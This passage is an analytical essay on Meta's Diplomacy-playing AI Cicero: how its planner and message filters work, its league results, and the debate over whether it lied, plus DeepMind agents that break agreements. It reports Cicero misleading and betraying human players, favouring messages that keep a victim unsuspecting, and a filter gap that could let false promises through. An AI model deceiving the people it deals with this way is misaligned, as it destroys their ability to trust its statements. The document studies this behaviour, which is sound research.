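If Cicero would gain 0.02 by breaking its word, the partner in the simulation faces a Cicero that keeps its word about half the time, while the real one would always break it. If the gain is 0.005, the simulated Cicero is less reliable than the real one.

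The other part of the formula, the value function, does little to discourage betrayal because its inputs are the board and recent orders, not messages. It can account for Cicero's attack on a neighbour, but not for an earlier promise to leave that neighbour alone. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

In an online Q&A, the research team said through its account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for departing from human-like play. If every action has the same expected value, the penalty determines its choice. When Cicero is certain to lose, it may therefore retaliate against whoever attacked it, because people tend to do that.

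A weak pull towards the anchor policy also protects Cicero from manipulation. After Russia's false thanks, the anchor policy gave an 85% chance that England's army would go to Belgium. If all of the remaining 15% went to Norway, the pull towards Belgium would be 0.003 × ln(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. Cicero would still choose Norway if it were worth over 0.005 more than Belgium. A larger λ would make Cicero more likely to keep its promises, but also more likely to act on agreements that other players had invented.

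### France and England in the Channel

Bakhtin and colleagues show how conversation affects Cicero's planning in a game where it plays France. France and England are fighting around the English Channel, and both would benefit from stopping. Cicero proposes a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compare three possible replies from England.

| England's reply | Cicero's prediction or assessment | Cicero's orders |
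|---|---|---|
| It will leave the Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | An 85% chance that England withdraws to the North Sea | Withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast |
| It refuses, because it can't trust France not to betray it | About a 90% chance that England attacks | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps armies on the coast |
| It will leave the Channel if France moves its units from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium | Giving up Kiel and Holland would leave France too exposed | Withdraws the fleet but keeps armies on the coast |

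The board is the same in all three cases, so the different plans result only from the replies. In the third case, Cicero turns down a proposal that would be bad for it. Cicero predicts England's orders from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what England would gain by doing something else. It has no separate component that decides whether England is lying.

The second reply is the most relevant to self-knowledge, because England explains its refusal by saying what it believes about France. But Cicero could predict the attack without representing that belief, because players who send such messages probably often attack, and the anchor model could have learned this from past games.

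The reply can also affect the prediction indirectly, because the anchor policy for both players depends on the messages. A hostile reply may make the simulated France less likely to withdraw, which gives the simulated England more reason to stay and fight. The published figure of about 90% combines both effects, so we can't tell from it how much of the prediction depends on what England expects France to do.

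### How far this counts as a second-order model

In its calculation with England, Cicero simulates a policy for each player, and the simulated England adjusts its orders to the simulated Cicero's. Cicero's model of England therefore includes a model of Cicero, so it is second-order in a limited sense.

A good objection is that any program that looks for an equilibrium, including poker programs, has to compute a policy for itself, which its simulated opponents respond to. If that were enough, almost every program of this type would have a model of itself as seen by others.

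Cicero predicts what each partner expects it to do based on the messages that partner has read, and this prediction can differ from what Cicero actually plans to do. It can therefore use a partner's mistaken expectations, such as when Austria doesn't know about Cicero's secret deal with Germany.

The model is still crude. Within the simulation, England responds to the same policy that Cicero follows, and Cicero has no separate estimate of what England believes, such as a 70% chance that France will keep its word. Cicero also assumes that England would interpret the conversation and value the position as Cicero does.

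It also misses anything England has heard elsewhere. If Germany privately warns England that France is planning an attack, the real England may become suspicious, but the simulated England won't unless the warning shows up in England's messages to France or in its orders.

Cicero also uses the same range of possible types for every partner. It doesn't learn that one player considers it reliable while another considers it treacherous. It can respond to an angry message or a recent attack because these affect the anchor policy, but it keeps no separate record of its reputation.

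Cicero also doesn't model further layers of belief, such as what England thinks France expects England to do. The two simulated policies keep adjusting to each other, so each indirectly reflects the other's reactions. But Cicero can't represent a case in which England is right about France's plans and wrong about what France expects from England.

Cicero meets the first part of the test proposed earlier for the claim about self-knowledge, because it contains a quantity that represents what another player expects it to do, and this quantity changes when that player receives a new message. The test also requires that Cicero play worse without this quantity, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

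The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* report simulated games in which one version of Cicero played six programs that imitated people. A version that sent no messages averaged 13.7%, and one that also ignored messages when planning averaged 10.8%. The reported margins are 1.2 and 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When Cicero ignores messages, it also loses what its partners have said about their own plans, not just their view of Cicero.

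A better experiment would let Cicero use the conversation to predict England's orders but hide the conversation from the simulated Cicero that England responds to. If Cicero then played worse, the cause would be its poorer estimate of what England expects. None of the published comparisons isolates this effect.

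## How Cicero chooses messages by the reactions it predicts

After Cicero's planner chooses its orders, a separate language model, the dialogue model, writes several possible messages. A series of filters then rejects any that make no sense, contradict the plan or would probably lead the recipient to do something unhelpful to Cicero.

### A language model that writes to a plan

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a model trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 human games with dialogue, which contain about 12.9 million messages. It learned to predict each message from the sender's rating on a five-point scale and what the sender could see at the time, including the board, recent orders and all of the sender's conversations. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to five so that the model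 imitates the better players.

A model trained only in this way can write plausible messages, but it has no access to Cicero's plans, so its messages might request support for a move that Cicero isn't going to make. The researchers therefore gave it another input, the intent, which consists of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. They define a message's intent as the actions the two players would most likely take, this turn and over the next few, if they exchanged no further messages after it.

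For example, if Cicero is playing France and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the model might generate a message asking whether England would support the move. Bakhtin and colleagues also show messages for several intents on the same board, with Cicero as England. When the intent is to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, the model generates requests for support to both countries. When the intent is to help France take Belgium, it generates an offer of support to France.

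The intent also means the dialogue model needs to learn much less about which moves are possible or sensible, because planning only considers legal moves.

### Working out what people meant

The human games contained messages and orders, but no record of what players intended when they wrote each message. The researchers could have used each turn's final orders as labels, but a player might have lied or changed plans after a later message.

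They instead trained another model to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as the labels. They cut off each conversation right after the message being labeled, so that later changes of plan wouldn't affect the label. They then added an invented exchange in which both players say "I've entered those orders", so that the model would predict orders as if the players had reached an agreement.

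To deal with lies, the researchers trained this model only on turns in which the players had probably been truthful. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a dialogue model estimated how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given what the players had said and done. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. This method detects lies by the reaction they would probably provoke, so it could miss a lie that the victim was unlikely to notice or mention.

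The researchers tested the labels on a small set of 194 messages that they had matched by hand to the orders mentioned. A simple baseline predicted the right orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, and adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%. Removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%, a gain of about eight messages.

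### What Cicero asks the other player to do

During play, the planner supplies the intent. Cicero's half of the intent is always the set of orders it currently plans to submit. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate, but it can also reveal an attack to the intended victim.

The recipient's half is closer to a proposal. Cicero uses two models, one that predicts the recipient's orders and one of what people tend to discuss at that point in a conversation. It considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one under each model. From these, it chooses the one that would be best for itself, given its own planned orders.

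Suppose Cicero is playing Austria in the deal over Bohemia, and predicts a 60% chance that Italy's army will hold, a 25% chance that it will help attack Trieste, a 12% chance that it will support Austria's march and a 3% chance that it will go to Piedmont. Only actions with a probability of at least 6% qualify, which rules out Piedmont. Support is the best outcome for Austria, so Cicero will propose it if the other model rates it as a natural topic. The intent can therefore include an action that Cicero doesn't expect unless it asks for it.

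If no action passes both tests, Cicero uses the action that its imitation model predicts people would be most likely to discuss. It also uses this model for the orders in later turns, which it doesn't plan strategically.

### How much the intent improved the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues compared the full dialogue model with two simpler versions. One read only the conversation, and the other also read information about the game but received no intent. Two expert players, both co-authors, rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations they had selected as interesting. They didn't know which model had written each message.

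| Model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With game information | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With game information and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Game information made the largest difference to whether messages were consistent with the board. Adding the intent made only four more messages consistent with the board, but twelve more consistent with the plan. A "high quality" message had to be notably better than an average human's, so even the full model met this standard only a little over a third of the time.

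### Checking that a message fits the plan

The dialogue model sometimes writes messages that contradict its intent. It can also produce nonsense, such as references to moves that never happened. Sixteen classifiers are used to detect nonsense. They were trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, and together they rejected 53% of the messages generated in games against people.

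The intent-correspondence filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders noticeably less likely. It uses a model that predicts orders from conversations to estimate the probability of those orders before the message and again as if Cicero had sent it. The threshold for rejection is a drop of 0.005, or half a percentage point.

Suppose Cicero plans to march to Bohemia and the model gives the march a probability of 40%. A message proposing the march might raise the estimate to 70% and pass. A message saying that the army will stay in Vienna might lower the estimate to 10%, so Cicero would not send it.

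To choose the threshold, the researchers used 1,013 messages from five games against people. Experts had marked 20 of these as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%), so only about one in twenty rejected messages was a marked contradiction.

The wrongly rejected messages may not have been much of a loss. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero judged that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly contradict the plan but were bad dialogue or "generic waffle". In the live games, the filter rejected 18.78% of generated messages.

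This filter gives Cicero a rough estimate of how its messages affect what other players expect it to do. The *Supplementary Materials* describe the filter's purpose as reinforcing the partner's belief that Cicero will carry out its plan.

### Predicting the recipient's response

A message can match Cicero's plan perfectly and still be a mistake. If Cicero is about to attack Trieste, telling Austria would be honest and would also ruin the attack. Cicero therefore has a value filter, which estimates how each candidate message would affect the result of its planned orders:

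1. It adds the candidate to the conversation, as if Cicero had already sent it.
2. It asks the imitation model for a new anchor policy based on this longer conversation.
3. It repeats the pairwise planning with the recipient to get a new prediction of the recipient's orders.
4. It calculates the expected value of Cicero's planned orders against that prediction.

Return to Cicero as Austria, which wants Italian support for its march. Suppose its expected final score is 0.20 with support and 0.15 without it. One candidate message gives a 70% chance of support, so its value is

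0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.185

Another gives a 40% chance:

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.170

Cicero normally compares eight candidate messages. The filter acts if the best and worst values differ by at least 0.007, about a twentieth of an average player's score, or if the best is at least 1.1 times the worst. If the two messages above are the best and worst of the eight, the filter acts because their values differ by 0.015, even though their ratio, about 1.09, is below the 1.1 threshold.

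The ratio test matters more when Cicero is doing badly. If the worst message has a value of 0.03, another with a value of 0.033 is enough to trigger the filter, even though they differ by only 0.003.

Once triggered, the filter removes the three worst messages, and Cicero chooses at random from the other five. Suppose the eight messages give chances of support of 70%, 66%, 62%, 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. A random choice from all eight would give an average chance of 56%. Removing the last three raises the average to about 63%, still below the best message's 70%.

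The researchers chose not to have Cicero always send the highest-ranked message. They wanted to prevent the worst mistakes without restricting the dialogue too much, and set the thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When all eight messages have nearly the same value, their ranking may mostly reflect errors in the estimates.

### Why messages count only through beliefs

Training a network to predict the final score directly from a message would be simpler, but this could easily confuse cause and effect. Players already in a successful alliance probably send many friendly messages, so a friendly message could look valuable even if it changed nothing. Russia's false thanks, described earlier, exploited a similar mistake.

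The value filter reduces this problem by assuming that a message can affect the result only by changing beliefs. In the calculation, the message changes the anchor policy, which influences the recipient's predicted orders, and those orders affect the expected score. The filter does not score a message on how friendly it is or how closely it resembles messages written by past winners.

Planning also lowers the predicted chance that the recipient will follow a suggestion that would hurt it, as with Russia's false thanks. This correction is weaker when a request would hurt the recipient only slightly, so Cicero could still overestimate the effect of thanking Italy for support Italy never promised.

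The new message changes both the simulated Cicero and the simulated recipient, so, as in the Channel example, the result doesn't show how much of the effect depends on what the recipient expects of Cicero.

### Keeping an attack secret

When the filter calculates the recipient's new policy, it assumes that the recipient knows the conversation and the board but has to guess which orders Cicero has chosen, as a real player would.

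Suppose Cicero is now playing Italy and has decided to attack Trieste. In the earlier table, the attack is worth 3*p* − 1 points, where *p* is the chance that Austria marches and leaves Trieste without enough protection. The attack is worth 1.4 points after a friendly message that makes *p* 0.8, but −0.7 after a message that reveals the attack and reduces *p* to 0.1. If the simulated Austria already knew about the attack, it would always guard Trieste. The attack would then be worth −1 after every message, and the filter couldn't separate careless messages from discreet ones.

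The value filter therefore favours messages that keep a victim unsuspecting, including outright lies. The correspondence filter works against such lies. If Cicero promises to support Austria's march while planning to attack, the promise should make the attack look less likely, so the correspondence filter should reject the message. A vague message about the war with Turkey could pass both filters, because it neither reveals the attack nor makes it seem less likely.

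This protection against lying has a gap if the threshold applies to the simple difference between the two probabilities, as the published description suggests. An attack with an initial probability below 0.5% cannot become 0.5 percentage points less likely, so a false promise not to make it could pass. Such low probabilities may be fairly common, because each action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units, and the probability is divided among many possible sets.

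### Whether the filters helped

Bakhtin and colleagues asked Diplomacy experts to compare a message that the value filter had accepted with one it had rejected in each of 127 situations. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The test measured the experts' opinions of the messages, and an opponent might have reacted differently.

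The simulated games provide no evidence that Cicero's system for controlling messages improved its score. Against six programs that imitated people, the full Cicero averaged 32.0% (±1.7 points), while a version without intents or filters averaged 35.5% (±1.8 points). Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an even one-seventh share.

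The games against imitation programs are a poor test of the filters. Without filters, Cicero sent more messages, and the imitation programs tended to respond well to frequent friendly contact, whatever the messages said. When the researchers made the full Cicero send about four times as many messages, its score rose to 50.4%. The same change had little effect against other copies of Cicero.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly how much message content matters. In games among copies of Cicero, agents that sent only messages about game actions gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than agents that sent random messages from old games, a difference that could be due to chance.

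These results do not adequately support the claim about self-knowledge. Cicero estimates how a message changes what others expect of it, but removing the filters that use this estimate did not make it play measurably worse. Copies of Cicero may also react to messages differently from people, and the researchers report no comparison of how Cicero plays against humans with and without the filters.

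### What Cicero could not plan to say

An intent contains only orders, so Cicero can't plan to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret for strategic reasons. The dialogue model may still write such messages because people often do, but the planner doesn't choose them for their strategic effect.

Suppose Cicero would benefit from knowing whether Germany has promised to help France. A good player might ask Germany and use the answer, or even a suspicious delay, to decide what to do. The value filter can estimate how the question would affect Germany's orders, but it doesn't account for what Cicero might learn from the reply.

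Sharing information about a third player presents a similar problem. Cicero might gain by telling Russia that Turkey is planning an attack, but the intent for a message to Russia includes only Cicero's and Russia's orders, so it can't include Turkey's plan.

The researchers considered broader intents, including the actions of third players and the tone of a message, but decided against them because they would be harder to identify in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. Unusual combinations could also make the dialogue model less reliable.

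Cicero could contradict itself even in a simple conversation about orders. In one test game, playing Austria, it asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to that move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it. The correspondence filter wasn't built to catch this mistake, because it checks messages only against Cicero's own planned orders, not against the orders Cicero was seeking from the recipient.

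Unlike Cicero, *BEDA* (2025), a later method for strategic dialogue, explicitly estimates the other party's beliefs and uses those estimates to determine what a message may contain. When the aim is to cooperate, for example, it limits the message to what follows from knowledge both sides share.

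## Whether human players cooperated with Cicero, and what its promises were worth

Tests among programs could not show whether Cicero's messages worked on people, so the best evidence comes from its games with human players.

### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908, so a game took less than two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages.

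Cicero's average score was 25.8%, well above an even share of 14.3%. The even share is a more useful comparison than the opponents' average of 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the seven scores in a game always sum to 100%.

Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The person in first place averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Among all 83 participants, including those who played only once, Cicero ranked 10th. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, although the organisers ranked players by their best three games, which helps anyone who plays more than three.

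The league results show that Cicero was a strong player, but not why. Diplodocus averaged 27% in its own tournament against people, where nobody could send messages. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the opponents were different, but tactics alone can produce a result of this size. Good tactics might also win allies, since people have reason to join a player who is doing well, whatever it writes to them.

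### Separating talk from tactics

As one measure of cooperation, the *Supplementary Materials* count how often players supported each other's units in the league games. They compare Cicero's real orders with those it would have played at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, and with those Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have played in the same positions. The figures are averages per game.

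| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed a result | Supported moves that took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The last two columns include support both given and received. Since a support order has to match the other unit's move, the last column is the best measure of coordination. Diplodocus gives plenty of support, but much of it is for moves that the other unit doesn't make.

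Talking raised Cicero's matches with other players' orders by about a quarter, to roughly three-quarters of the human figure. The conversations therefore helped Cicero coordinate with people, perhaps mainly by letting it learn what its partners were going to do. The researchers compared both sets of Cicero's orders (with and without talking) with the orders people gave after the conversation, so the improvement could come from Cicero adapting to its partners, partners adapting to Cicero, or both.

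The *Supplementary Materials* also report simulated games between versions of Cicero and programs that imitate people, with 280 games for each pairing. The table includes several versions not discussed earlier. An even share is again 14.3%, and the reported margins are at most 1.9 points.

| One player | Against six imitation programs | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
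| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation program, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |

In games with the imitation programs, messages raised scores more than tactics did. Cicero scored below an even share without messages, despite its planning. With extra messages, a program that only imitates people scored almost as much as the version of Cicero with the weaker value function.

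The content of the messages hardly affected the score. The talkative Cicero scored 50.4% with intents and 52.0% without them, and the ordinary Cicero scored 35.8% when only its filters against nonsense were removed. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, the imitation programs respond well to frequent messages because, in the human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well.

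Messages mattered less in games among copies of Cicero. A copy that neither sent nor read messages scored 3.8 points lower, and one with a replacement value function scored 6.1 points lower, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the second drop is larger.

Human players probably fall somewhere in between. They can recognise empty chatter, but they may well avoid or attack a neighbour who never replies. Cicero used the talkative settings in the league, so some of its success with people could have come from answering often and promptly, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the league with a silent Cicero.

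Two later experiments also favour tactics over communication, though neither is conclusive. In the 180 games mentioned earlier between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. That was 14 times the estimated benefit of using their best form of communication instead of random messages.

In the other experiment, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser for 41 people in 12 games (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*). Each turn, a player randomly received suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested orders and 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The acceptance rates for messages understate how much players used them, because players often reworded a suggested message instead of accepting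 it. Players did better in turns with suggested orders, best with both and worse with messages alone, but the effects were small.

### Games in which people knew about Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues then studied communication with people more directly in 24 games, each with two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. People filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and they knew from the start that at least one opponent was a program.

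The researchers asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. Players also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie and each message they received as true or a lie, and they guessed which opponents were programs. To connect 27,665 messages with orders, the researchers trained a parser, a program that converts a sentence into a structured statement such as "the German fleet moves to Sweden".

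Under their definitions, a player breaks a commitment if it says it will make a move and then orders something else. A player persuades another if it suggests a move that the other had not planned and the other then makes it.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. Its lead was smallest as Italy (4.1 to 3.9) and largest as Austria (7.9 to 1.0).

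Its communication was less impressive.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. The way Cicero chooses its requests may explain part of the gap. It requests only actions that it already predicts are reasonably likely, and a request for something the recipient was going to do anyway doesn't count as persuasion under this definition. People may also have resisted suggestions from a player they thought was a program.

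Cicero and human players broke commitments almost equally often per game, with about 1.3 detected cases for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. Cicero seems more honest than people when the cases are counted per message, because it sent about 205 messages per game and a person sent about 107.

The detector was also rough. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 as deceptive. Experts judged only 20 of those deceptive and found eight others it had missed. It cannot recognise a false offer of alliance that mentions no moves, and it counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment. People also disagree about what counts as a lie. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, the senders marked 75 as lies and experts marked 16, but only three messages were on both lists.

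Despite Cicero's record, the people it played marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These judgements were mostly wrong. Recipients correctly identified only five of the lies that people told each other.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, they were largely right, because Cicero keeps no separate record of past betrayals.

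In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, but in 17% that the programs did. In about half of responses, they said they had not been able to make plans with the programs, compared with 31% for other people.

These results are the clearest sign that other players' opinion of Cicero matters. Its reputation was worse than its conduct, and people lied to it more. Cicero had no way to plan around a poor reputation, but a player that could estimate how suspicious others were might explain itself more carefully or offer help first.

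The players may have judged Cicero more harshly because they thought they had spotted it. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the players' guesses about who was a program with an F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of programs found. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The researchers conclude from this that Cicero can no longer pass as human among people who know such programs exist.

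The final figure is less decisive than it looks, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score covered all six opponents, someone who labelled everybody as Cicero would get about 0.8. In the 2022 league, where players had no warning that a particular game included a program, nobody raised the possibility during play, and one person voiced the suspicion in the chat after a game.

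### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful". In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that it turned out to be "an expert liar". They quote Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying it would "never intentionally backstab", and dispute this with examples from its games.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero could not merely have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it approached England.

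Park and colleagues also describe two betrayals. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. Park and colleagues also count Cicero's false claim about a girlfriend as a lie.

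The examples show that Cicero misled people, but premeditation is harder to establish. It would require Cicero to plan the attack, choose the reassurance to conceal it, and keep to both over several messages. Cicero's planner chooses orders only for the current turn, so a promise about what France will do if somebody invades next year doesn't come from a strategic plan.

Even for the current turn, Cicero can contradict itself without a lasting plan to deceive. It replans after every message, so it can favor peace after a friendly exchange with England, then war a minute later after a message from Germany. Each message it sends might match its plan at the time. The *Supplementary Materials* note that the league version handled each conversation on a separate computer, so a message could also be slightly out of date about conversations with other players.

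The correspondence filter could also have failed, as it did for about a third of the contradictions in its test. Readers can't tell from a transcript which of these explanations is right, because it doesn't include the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote each message. Publishing those plans with the disputed messages would settle much of the argument.

Broken agreements are much easier to explain. Cicero aims to make its messages match its current plan, but no rule requires its plan to match its earlier messages. After promising England an empty border zone, it will still attack if the attack becomes valuable enough. In the example calculated earlier, the promise's influence was worth only about a twentieth of an average score. Cicero's value filter also tends to reject messages that would spoil the attack, such as a warning to England.

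Cicero's answer to Russia is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the planner doesn't produce explanations. The answer may happen to be accurate, if Cicero did predict a Russian attack, but no part of the system checks whether it is.

Park and colleagues also overstate what the training did when they say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" part of its data. Only the model that labels messages with intents was limited to truthful turns. The dialogue model also learned from messages in which people lied. If a player promised support and then attacked, the label would normally show the promised support, so the dialogue model learned to write promises that match the intent it is given. Whether those messages are honest during play depends on that intent.

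The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bakhtin and colleagues call a message honest if it reflects what Cicero plans to do when it sends the message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, and they say the system need not have beliefs or goals. England ends up with the same false belief whether Cicero lied or changed its plan without saying so.

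By the second definition, Cicero's design encourages some deception, because it rewards silence and vagueness when Cicero plans an attack. But a handful of selected exchanges can't show how common this was among 5,277 messages. The rates Wongkamjan and colleagues measured suggest that Cicero broke its word about as often per game as the people it played. That makes "expert liar" an exaggeration, and "never intentionally backstab" at best describes Cicero's intentions when it made each promise.

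### Relationships beyond the current turn

Needing allies next year gives human players another reason to keep promises. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not account for this because it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions.

Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, could gain 0.02 of the total score by breaking its promise to Austria, but Austria would then refuse to cooperate for six turns and Italy would lose 0.005 each turn. The later losses would total 0.03, more than the gain, so a player that thought ahead would keep the promise.

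The value function would include some of Cicero's later losses from the attack, but none caused by the broken promise itself. Cicero also can't decide to keep a promise at a small loss so that Austria will trust it more next year.

The league's rules made these mistakes less damaging. Games had at most 16 turns of movement, and because usernames were hidden, a betrayed player could not recognise Cicero in the next game. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be more demanding, because players discuss their plans in more detail.

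### Agents that punish broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied what happens when the victims of a betrayal do remember it. They let agents trained for no-press Diplomacy make formal agreements instead of talking in English. Each agreement covers only the next turn and restricts the orders two players may give.

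The agents could make two kinds of agreement. In a peace agreement, each side promises not to enter provinces the other occupies or supply centres the other owns, and not to help anyone else do so. In the more detailed kind, the two sides agree on every order each will give. Any agent can propose such a deal, but it takes effect only if both choose it, and each agent can choose only one partner per turn.

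To evaluate a deal, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it. It then uses the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If one deal gains Austria 3 points and Italy 1, the product is 3. A deal that gains each of them 2 points has a product of 4, so the agent would choose that one.

With binding agreements, negotiating agents won up to 56% more often than silent ones when they could only agree to peace, and up to 2.49 times as often when they could agree on exact orders. The silent agents used the same networks to choose their moves, so this comparison isolates the value of coordination much better than the league does. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

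Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their agreements. A simple deviator makes an agreement and then chooses its orders as if it had not. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and chooses the orders that best exploit this. In the deal over Bohemia, a conditional deviator playing Italy would assume that Austria will march. It would then attack Trieste, because attacking would be worth 2 points and keeping its promise only 1.

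Conditional deviators won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators, which kept acting as if the deviators would keep their agreements, no matter how many they had broken. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave the negotiators two possible defences.

A binary negotiator stops making agreements with anyone who has broken one with it, for the rest of the game. A sanctioning agent goes further and tries to harm the offender. It chooses the action with the highest value of

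Vᵢ − αVⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the sanctioning agent's estimate of its own chance of winning, and Vⱼ is its estimate of the offender's. The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to harming the offender, and the researchers used α = 1. Suppose one action leaves both players with a 20% chance of winning, and another leaves the agent with 18% and the offender with 10%. The first action has a value of 0 and the second 0.08, so the agent chooses the second, giving up two percentage points of its own chance to reduce the offender's by ten.

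Refusing further deals with deviators greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes removed it. Sanctions worked even better. When most players were sanctioning agents, a conditional deviator won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

A deviator might do better by waiting, so Kramár and colleagues built one that keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking it is above one threshold and the other players' remaining strength to retaliate is below another. They tested different thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with over 40,000 games for each setting. The table gives results for the best thresholds.

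| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it began to break them | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a sanctioning agent, across all games | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

The learned deviator became almost completely honest because dishonesty no longer helped it except late in the game. Human players often follow a similar strategy, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

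The arrangement isn't fully stable. The learned deviator still has a small advantage, and punishment hurts the player who carries it out. If the agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing and others might start to cheat. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games between the same players, or a system for tracking reputations, could help.

These agents also have an easier task than a person in a full-press game. Their agreements state exactly which orders are forbidden, so everyone involved can tell when somebody has broken one. A promise like "I'll keep an eye on the North Sea for you" is much more open to dispute, and the experts and players who labelled lies in the games with Cicero rarely agreed.

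The experiment bears on the claim that competent play requires a model of how others see the player. The learned deviator acts like a player protecting its reputation, but it never estimates what anyone thinks of it. It needs only two features of the position and two thresholds that the researchers tuned by trial. The sanctioning agents record other players' offences but do not estimate how trustworthy they themselves appear.

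This works because the sanctioning agents follow a known rule. Each agent trusts a player until that player breaks an agreement with it, then punishes the player for the rest of the game. The agent therefore either trusts a player or doesn't, depending on a visible event. Human partners hear rumours, sometimes forgive, and vary in how suspicious they are. They also suspected Cicero more than its behaviour justified. A threshold tuned against one group of people could fail with another, and a player might then need to estimate how much each partner trusts it. Kramár and colleagues didn't test their agents with people.

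### Judging an offer by the temptation behind it

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe CTRL-D, a lie detector that uses Cicero's value function to estimate how much a player would gain by making an offer and then breaking it.

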